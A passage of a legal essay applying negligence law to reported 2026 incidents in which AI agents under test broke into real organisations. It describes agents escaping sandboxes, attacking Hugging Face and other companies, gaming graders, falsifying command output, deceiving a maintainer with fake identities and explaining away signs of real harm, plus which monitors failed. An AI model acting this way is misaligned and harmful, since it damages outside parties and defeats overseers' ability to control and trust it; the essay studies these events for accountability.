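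OpenAI could also have expected some tasks to be impossible. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its exercises might have no solution, and Wijk and colleagues give their estimate as 30–40%. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away much of the reason to cheat, but it would also have made the test less useful, since a developer wants to know whether a new model can do what older ones could not. Letting agents report a task as impossible and stop might have been a better precaution, although nobody knows how many would have done so.

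A developer could also argue that more security might not have been enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This argument helps a developer accused of leaving out one more barrier, but it is much less help to one accused of running the test again two days after finding a compromise, because that developer could have waited.

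OpenAI's best defence is probably that a few odd events among millions of runs are easier to spot in hindsight. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the information available at the time. OpenAI relies on this defence even in its main concession, the statement in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But in a blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

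The change from "could" to "should" matters because "should" implies that OpenAI fell short of some standard, not just that a different response was possible. That standard may not be the legal one, since a company can hold itself to a higher standard or apologise for things that were not careless. Still, a jury would probably find the blog post more persuasive than an expert witness hired to say that the response was adequate.

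### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. It had worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about its models' attack on its own systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in the research cluster. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which made OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same attack, according to the account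 of OpenAI's security conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

By OpenAI's own account, the attack on Hugging Face triggered none of its alarms. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack. This supports a separate claim of careless monitoring, even if a court thought the sandbox was good enough.

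Hugging Face's defences also had gaps, as OpenAI might point out. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and the attack took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The flaws are weak evidence of carelessness because nobody knew about them, and the exposed logins the agents started with belonged to Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face also caught the agents within days, whereas OpenAI did not.

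### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

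Wijk and colleagues mostly agree with OpenAI about the causes, and both emphasise the impossible tasks and the message board. They differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI's first statement described models trying to steal test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The agents had misunderstood that system, which in OpenAI's version would have accepted answers they had already worked out by cheating. The difference in motive matters little for liability, but it suggests that a developer should be careful about predicting where a model will go from what it would gain there.

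The instructions also told agents to use only one specified flaw in each exercise, so OpenAI had not asked for anything like this attack. That would matter in a claim that OpenAI intended the harm, but in a negligence claim it mainly shows that written instructions are a poor way to contain agents.

Wijk and colleagues could say much less about responsibility and warning signs. OpenAI set the period they examined, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. They examined the record of the first agent believed to have taken administrator control on 26 June, and found that it had also come across a message board. So evidence of the board was in OpenAI's files before the restart. They had agreed not to judge whether somebody should have acted on that evidence, and a developer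 could not fairly cite their report as a finding that it had been careful.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and refuse access in future. The objection has some merit. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected some of its judgement calls. But the investigators disclosed these limits themselves and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They also pressed for more data and got it, increasing the transcripts' coverage of the relevant activity from about 30% to over 90%.

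A more serious weakness is that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people to read. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Relying on OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's account changed considerably in five weeks. Its statement of 21 July, which it called preliminary, did not mention the internet access in May, the June alert or the compromise found on 5 July. A week later Hugging Face published a detailed report on the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that report's 23 pages with OpenAI's brief update. Anyone judging OpenAI in July would have thought the attack came without warning. OpenAI's August report is far more candid, and most of the case for breach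 comes from it.

A court can rely on the parts of OpenAI's account that hurt the company, since it had no reason to invent an alert that its staff failed to act on. The court can also rely on the dates and extent of the intrusion, because Hugging Face kept its own records and the two investigations found the same stolen credentials.

Statements that help OpenAI and that only OpenAI could check deserve more caution. For example, OpenAI says that its leaders did not know about the message board and that, as far as it observed, the models' attempts to falsify their records never affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. These falsifications were small tests, and the two findings may concern different logs. But a developer's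 records are weaker evidence than usual when the system they describe was trying to alter them.

METR has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by agents from major developers, including faked results as well as escapes. After the Hugging Face incident, it called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help explain why the models attacked, but a court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would learn more from ordinary company documents, such as any report to managers from the team that saw the internet access in May, the on-call staff's notes from 27 June, and whatever staff wrote when they approved the restart.

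## Incident reports: tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

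The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine belonging to a made-up company and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environment. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither had noticed.

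### What the models did

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (1 run) | Took administrator control of a machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (4 runs) | Entered a company's database, downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted some | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
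| Claude Mythos 5 (1 run) | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen login details to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model (1 run) | Broke into one company's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program there | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of the runs.

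Three of the four models looked elsewhere after failing to reach or defeat their intended target. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model concluded that the internet around it was a complete replica.

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It then looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an account.

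The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, for which Irregular was not responsible. The model tried seven more times before the session ended.

### Searching old transcripts

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. The July search had missed a whole set of connected runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

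That is much better evidence than the first search provided, but milder incidents may remain undetected, and a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

The searches also bear on what Anthropic should have known. Anthropic had a record of the January break-in in its files for about seven months, and the other incidents began in April. A claimant could argue that a routine review in February would have exposed the open connection before anyone else was harmed. The burden of such a review seems small, since Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its search. Anthropic could reply that even its July search for such incidents missed the January run.

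### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real companies largely by mistake, because their written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. The company was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

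In September Anthropic still blamed the open connection, but it also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had seen during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

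The researchers also reconstructed the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Soon after it decided to publish the malicious software, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

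The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic replayed the run from that point, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying. Its tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak hints of unspoken doubts. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

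### A model's reasoning as testimony

A developer defending a lawsuit might treat a model's written reasoning like witness testimony, arguing that the break-in was an honest mistake because the model wrote that everything was simulated. Anthropic accepted roughly that account in July, with the full transcripts available, but changed its mind within six weeks.

Questioning the model afterwards is unreliable, because its answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission to attack the real company, but every time the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged that it had none.

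A model's written reasoning is more useful as evidence of what a monitor could have noticed than of why the model acted. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". Whatever the model believed, anyone reading that sentence at the time would have had good reason to check the connection. A court should be more sceptical when a developer uses the same text to explain the model's actions. Monitors can also believe a model too readily, as one of Anthropic's did in a later test when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

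A court can decide a negligence case without deciding what the models believed, but the explanation for their behavior affects P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. If the models were only misinformed, accurate instructions and a disconnected network would remove most of the danger. If they tend to explain away signs that they are doing harm, every future gap in containment is more dangerous, and reasonable care requires spending more on closing them.

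The September diagnosis also strengthens the case that the conduct was foreseeable, because Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models. It had also left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that taught models to accept failure when a task was impossible. Staff had found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake based on imperfect information. Its tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs, so the decision alone might not count as careless. But Anthropic would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

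### The same problem at Meta and Google

Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Meta would not give NPR (2026) further details.

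The US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Irregular may have made the error, but Meta was responsible for at least the approval process.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used login details it had found in public.

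According to Google, the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. Anthropic's experience suggests treating that account with some caution, because a model may stop once and carry on the next time. Google also has to infer what the model "realised" from its words and actions.

OpenAI also had incidents at Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents at Irregular were largely one problem at one supplier, and so had more to do with managing suppliers than with what models can do. This seems right about the open connection, which resembles the earlier example of several layers failing because they share a flaw. The argument is less convincing about what happened next, because Anthropic's models behaved quite differently from one another once they were online.

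### A deliberate connection in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident after deliberately connecting its test to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking for these runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

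In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so probably nobody has a claim in negligence. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented success, and a tester should not count the vigilance of outsiders as one of its own precautions.

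AISI's figures also show how misleading a developer's overall record can be. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's report implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. The two sets of runs are not comparable, and AISI counted any unauthorised action, including unsuccessful ones. But most of Anthropic's runs presumably did not combine an open connection with a target the model could not reach. A court estimating P should ask for the rate under the conditions of the test that went wrong.

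AISI allowed internet access because its agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the same model. Irregular has also argued that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. So the connection was not careless in itself. A claimant would have a stronger case arguing that the agents could reach too much of the internet or that they weren't watched closely enough.

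AISI concedes a good deal on both points. It already used finer network controls in all its other types of evaluation, so extending them to this one would probably have been a modest burden. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had no explicit list of what they must not do online. The misconduct also began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had told the public about Hugging Face.

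In AISI's favour, its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the misconduct had lasted up to three days, and AISI admits that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

### An open connection is an easier case

Several of the companies have stressed that their models did not escape. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* makes this point about Anthropic. The distinction does not help the companies much in a negligence case, because the models still entered third parties' systems.

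OpenAI can argue that nobody knew about the flaw its models exploited, but Anthropic and Irregular cannot argue that about an ordinary internet connection. Checking from inside the test environment whether it could reach the outside world would have taken very little time compared with runs lasting 10 hours or more. Under Hand's formula, the burden of that precaution (B) is therefore close to zero. The expected loss (P × L) is larger, because Anthropic itself wrote in July that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

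Causation is easier to prove as well, because Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

The developer's best remaining argument is probably that the victims' own security was poor. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a court might reduce the damages awarded to a company that had protected its systems badly. Poor security would not excuse the developer, which could easily have foreseen that some companies have weak passwords.

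### Answering for a contractor

A developer could also argue that Irregular was the careless party. Under the general rule in section 409 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company is not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, meaning someone it hires to do a job without controlling how they do it. If a householder hires a roofing firm and a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the firm normally pays.

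Under the rule, a company can still be liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring a contractor it should have known was incompetent or mishandling any part of the work it kept under its own control. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Irregular was an obviously poor choice, and hiring a specialist is usually evidence of care. But Anthropic kept control of much of the work. It supplied the models and ran them without their usual safeguards. It also wrote the instructions, which wrongly described the models as offline and set no limits on where they could look.

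American courts also make an exception for work that carries a special risk to others unless somebody takes particular precautions. The company that orders the work can be liable if the contractor carelessly fails to take them, even if the company chose the contractor well. A hacking test fits this description closely, because it endangers strangers unless somebody isolates it. But the *Restatement* states the exception in terms of physical harm, which makes a claim harder because most of the harm in these incidents was to data.

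English law has a narrower exception. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their flash powder set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held the company liable to the cinema's owner because the work was inherently dangerous. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the same court confined the exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking test on a properly disconnected network is not dangerous in that way, so an English claimant would do better to rely on the developer's own failure to check.

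The injured company could sue Irregular as well, and the contract between Irregular and the developer would probably determine how they split the cost. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to run an internal review but not an admission of legal liability.

### How closely to supervise an evaluator

A developer supervising a contractor with reasonable care would mostly check the few facts that outsiders' safety depends on. It would not have to rebuild the contractor's work.

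The first question is whether the test should be online at all. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. A short written agreement could have settled this. The developer should then check the connection itself, before the first run and after any change to the environment, because a contractor that has misunderstood the agreement will report in good faith that everything is in order.

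Someone should also search for the fictional companies' names, since both Anthropic's and Google's models attacked real companies that shared a name with the target. The instructions should list the systems the model may attack, and the command for giving up should work. If a test is supposed to be offline, any outside connection should immediately alert someone with authority to stop the run. None of this needs new research. Written limits alone would be a weak precaution for models that explain away evidence. Anthropic has since set requirements outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

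How much checking is reasonable also depends on what the developer has been told. Irregular notified the affected developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). From then on, none of them could reasonably assume a contractor's test was isolated. By August, other developers had much the same warning from public reports.

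An AI Incident Database entry dated 20 October describes tests by another outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, in which agents given an impossible task probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents reached the site again during a later test that nobody had approved. Epoch reported no access to private information.

### Companies that looked and companies that did not

These reports cannot show how common such incidents are across the industry, because they come from organisations that chose to look for them and publish what they found. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google had known about its incidents since late July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported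 them.

Developers can't rely on victims' complaints to reveal break-ins. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Comparing companies by their published incidents would therefore be unfair to the ones that searched hardest. Anthropic has released far more damaging detail about its models than Meta has, which may reflect worse conduct, a more thorough investigation or more candour. A developer with no incidents to report may have contained its models well or never searched its transcripts. Its clean record is useful evidence only if the developer can say how many runs it searched, how, and whether the search would have found an incident like Anthropic's in January.

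## Experiments: how often models take harmful actions

An incident report describes what a model did once. To estimate P, a court would also want to know how often the model would do it again and whether a particular precaution would have stopped it. Anthropic and OpenAI ran experiments on these questions after the summer's incidents.

### Re-enacting the incidents

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight of its models in them. In the main simulation, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, which it can only do by leaving the systems it is allowed to use and going onto what looks like the real internet. A well-behaved model would stop and report that it could not finish. An AI program called an auditor simulates the websites and people the model encounters, and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

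Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 33% and 31%. The other five models ranged from 12% to 39%, so Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but all eight models took severely harmful actions in some runs.

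A second re-enactment used ordinary software work that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows that an older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 had done severe harm in only 27% of runs in the hacking exercise, so a low rate on one kind of task is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

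Anthropic also staged a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, making the break-ins easy so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of the eight models attacked. Anthropic had also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task as intended, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

These results are mainly evidence that harm is foreseeable. A developer that now gives Mythos 5 an impossible hacking task and a route to the internet should expect harmful actions. But Anthropic ran the re-enactments after the incidents, so they are poor evidence of what Anthropic should have expected in the spring. The last result also bears on breach, because it suggests that a developer raises P when it lets models earn reward by cheating during training.

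### Changing one thing and running it again

A model's run leaves a record of what the model read, wrote and did. Researchers can cut the record off at a chosen point, change one piece of evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. Anthropic calls this resampling and used it on three of the four incidents.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
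| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | Never published its malicious software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder that only named systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three steps earlier |
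| Research model | Allowed it to end the task if the environment had failed | Gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real and years old | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only by reading |
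| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from its operators forbidding access | Left the company alone |

More evidence that the target was real had surprisingly little effect on whether Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan. In replays from the point where it was about to adopt the plan, the added evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Clear statements about permission, and a way to give up, reduced that share much more.

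This is close to the but-for question in a negligence case. A court normally has to imagine the answer, because nobody could moor the *Anna C* at its pier again with an attendant aboard and see whether it still sank. Researchers can run a similar test on a model hundreds of times.

Suppose the company attacked by the research model claims that the developer should have given the model a way to give up. The replays support that claim well, because the model took the exit every time when it had just lost its target. (From a later point, after it had started to consider whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.)

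The experiments are better evidence for repeating the limits whenever a model reaches a new system than for the claim that Anthropic should have listed the permitted systems in its original instructions. Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company, whereas the reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect within three steps. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

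### Where the comparison with but-for causation fails

Replaying a run can help show what the model would have done after a warning, but not what an engineer on call would have done after an alarm. This limitation matters because the defendant is the developer. In OpenAI's case, the staff's decision to let a run continue on 27 June, which a replay can't reproduce, may matter as much as anything the models did.

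Replays also produce rates, but a court has to decide whether the precaution would have prevented one particular harm. Suppose a model takes the harmful action in 45% of unchanged replays and in 20% of replays with the precaution. If the precaution never causes new harm, it prevents 25 of every 45 harmful outcomes. There is then about a 56% chance that it would have prevented the harm in the case, which is just enough to prove causation. A court that looked only at the drop of 25 percentage points could easily conclude that causation was not proved.

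The replays are also artificial. The model's earlier misconduct stayed in the record, which may have encouraged more of it, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. Most replays covered only a few steps, so they don't show whether a model that stopped would have started again later or whether one that continued would soon have stopped.

Even a neutral edit to a model's reasoning can appear to change its behavior. The research model backed away from its target in 5.5% of unchanged replays and in 14% of replays where the researchers had added a neutral sentence to its reasoning. The difference may be partly chance, but an expert who tests a precaution by editing a model's reasoning should compare it with a neutral edit as well as with no edit.

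Anthropic trusts resampling less than it trusts reading the model's reasoning, because resampling results are sensitive to details of the set-up. It used AI models to grade most outcomes, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Its greater confidence in comparisons helps a claimant somewhat, because but-for causation depends on a comparison.

Finally, these experiments require access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Encrypting a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it makes the best evidence about causation unavailable until someone decrypts the model.

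### Testing an earlier decision about training

Anthropic also tested its decision to leave the exercises about accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training. It took a copy of the model from midway through training and finished training it with more exercises about respecting limits. It then scored all three versions for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8.

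This comparison is cleaner than a replay because the two versions shared a history until the training changed. It would help a claimant argue that the training decision made the harm more likely. However, the extra exercises seem to have been broader than the early versions Anthropic had at the time. A better score for reasoning also does not prove that the model would have left a particular company alone.

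### Which safeguards would have caught the incidents

Anthropic then ran several safeguards over the records of the same three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers using Claude for hacking | Blocked near the start | Blocked near the start | Blocked near the start |
| Automatic check on each action, from a coding product | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
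| Monitor that reviews transcripts, including the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the run, but probably only because the model had described the harm itself |

The classifiers have the best results but would probably help a claimant least. The test instructions asked for a hacking exercise, which triggered the classifiers, so a developer could not have run the test with them on. The results show that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with a released model, but not that classifiers could have contained the model during the test.

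The check on each action is a more realistic precaution, though Anthropic does not use it in hacking tests because it would flag too many actions. The interruptions this would cause are part of the burden, B. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The research model's figure may be low because its attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

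The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 has an easy partial remedy. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the research model's own comments revealed its behavior, so hiding the reasoning everywhere would probably have meant missing that incident. Running the monitor both ways would take more computing time but little else, and a developer that has read these results would find it hard to justify running it only one way. The monitor reviews actions after they happen, so it would have prevented harm only if somebody had acted on its reports during the run.

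Anthropic reports that new monitors it built to block attempts to leave a sandbox catch these incidents reliably. Of the results, this is the weakest evidence of past carelessness, because the people who built the monitors already knew what had happened. It is better evidence of what a developer can do now.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI measured a hundredfold fall in attacks on infrastructure with its customers' instructions and software, compared with the lighter, more generic instructions it uses for testing research models. The fall looks like strong evidence for an easy precaution. The customer instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. They need not stop it from attempting its assigned exercise, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI should have used them in its tests from the start.

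The evidence for this figure is thin. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, but doesn't give the rates or name the models. Its report attributes the set-up to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the result would hold for the research model behind most of the attack.

Even a hundredfold cut in attempts may leave too many when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so such a cut would have left about seven. Those seven might have achieved much less, because the attackers relied heavily on one another's discoveries, but one agent is enough to break into a company. Under Hand's formula, the instructions would be well worth having but would not replace a better sandbox.

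OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. This result could help a claimant prove causation if a flag would have led the system to block the action or a person to stop the run.

Limiting how long agents can work may be another precaution. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the unauthorised message board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to measure their full ability. Smaller budgets would have made the test less dangerous but also less informative, and OpenAI's data don't show whether that trade-off would have been worthwhile.

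### Can the models get out if they try?

AISI, a public body, has measured models' ability to escape separately from their inclination to do so. Its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes 18 practice scenarios in which testers tell a model to break out of a sandbox that sits inside a stronger one. The models reliably escaped sandboxes with certain common configuration mistakes. None solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a flaw that was already public. Models succeeded more often when they could use more computing power.

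The first result is useful evidence of breach of duty. A developer whose sandbox has one of these common mistakes can hardly claim that a strong model was unlikely to find it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, presents the benchmark. Anyone can run most of it, so checking would be a small burden. While AISI was building the benchmark, one model found a way out that the designers had not intended.

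The more reassuring results are now out of date. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws in July, so a developer could no longer rely on the benchmark to argue that models exploit only publicly known ones. The benchmark also did not measure how often a model would try to escape without being told to.

### Simulated harm and real harm

In every run of Anthropic's main re-enactment that ended in severe harm, the model had written that something in its environment was fake. This was true in these tests, unlike in the original incidents. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

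A developer could therefore argue that the 82% figure overstates the danger to real people. The rate in AISI's live test, about 1 run in 5, gives this some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that rate, which is lower even though AISI also counted milder actions. But Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and every task was impossible, whereas AISI's exercise had a permitted solution, although faulty instructions hid it in some runs. Even the lower rate is alarming, because three independent runs would be about as likely as not to include at least one such action.

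Results in the same live test also varied greatly between models. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its task in 1 of 35 runs. These numbers are small, but a developer that chose safeguards based on GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have been badly prepared for Mythos 5.

A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave better than it otherwise would, which makes test results look too good. This may be true of Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model showed a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. But a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice,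 compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, a court should hesitate to treat the improvement as a fall in P of the same size.

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's re-enactment. However, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an event Anthropic rated as low in severity. A developer that cites a rate of zero should therefore be ready to explain how many runs the rate is based on and how closely they resembled real use.

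### What the tests before release missed

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the later re-enactment, Mythos 5 caused severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier assessment had not included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

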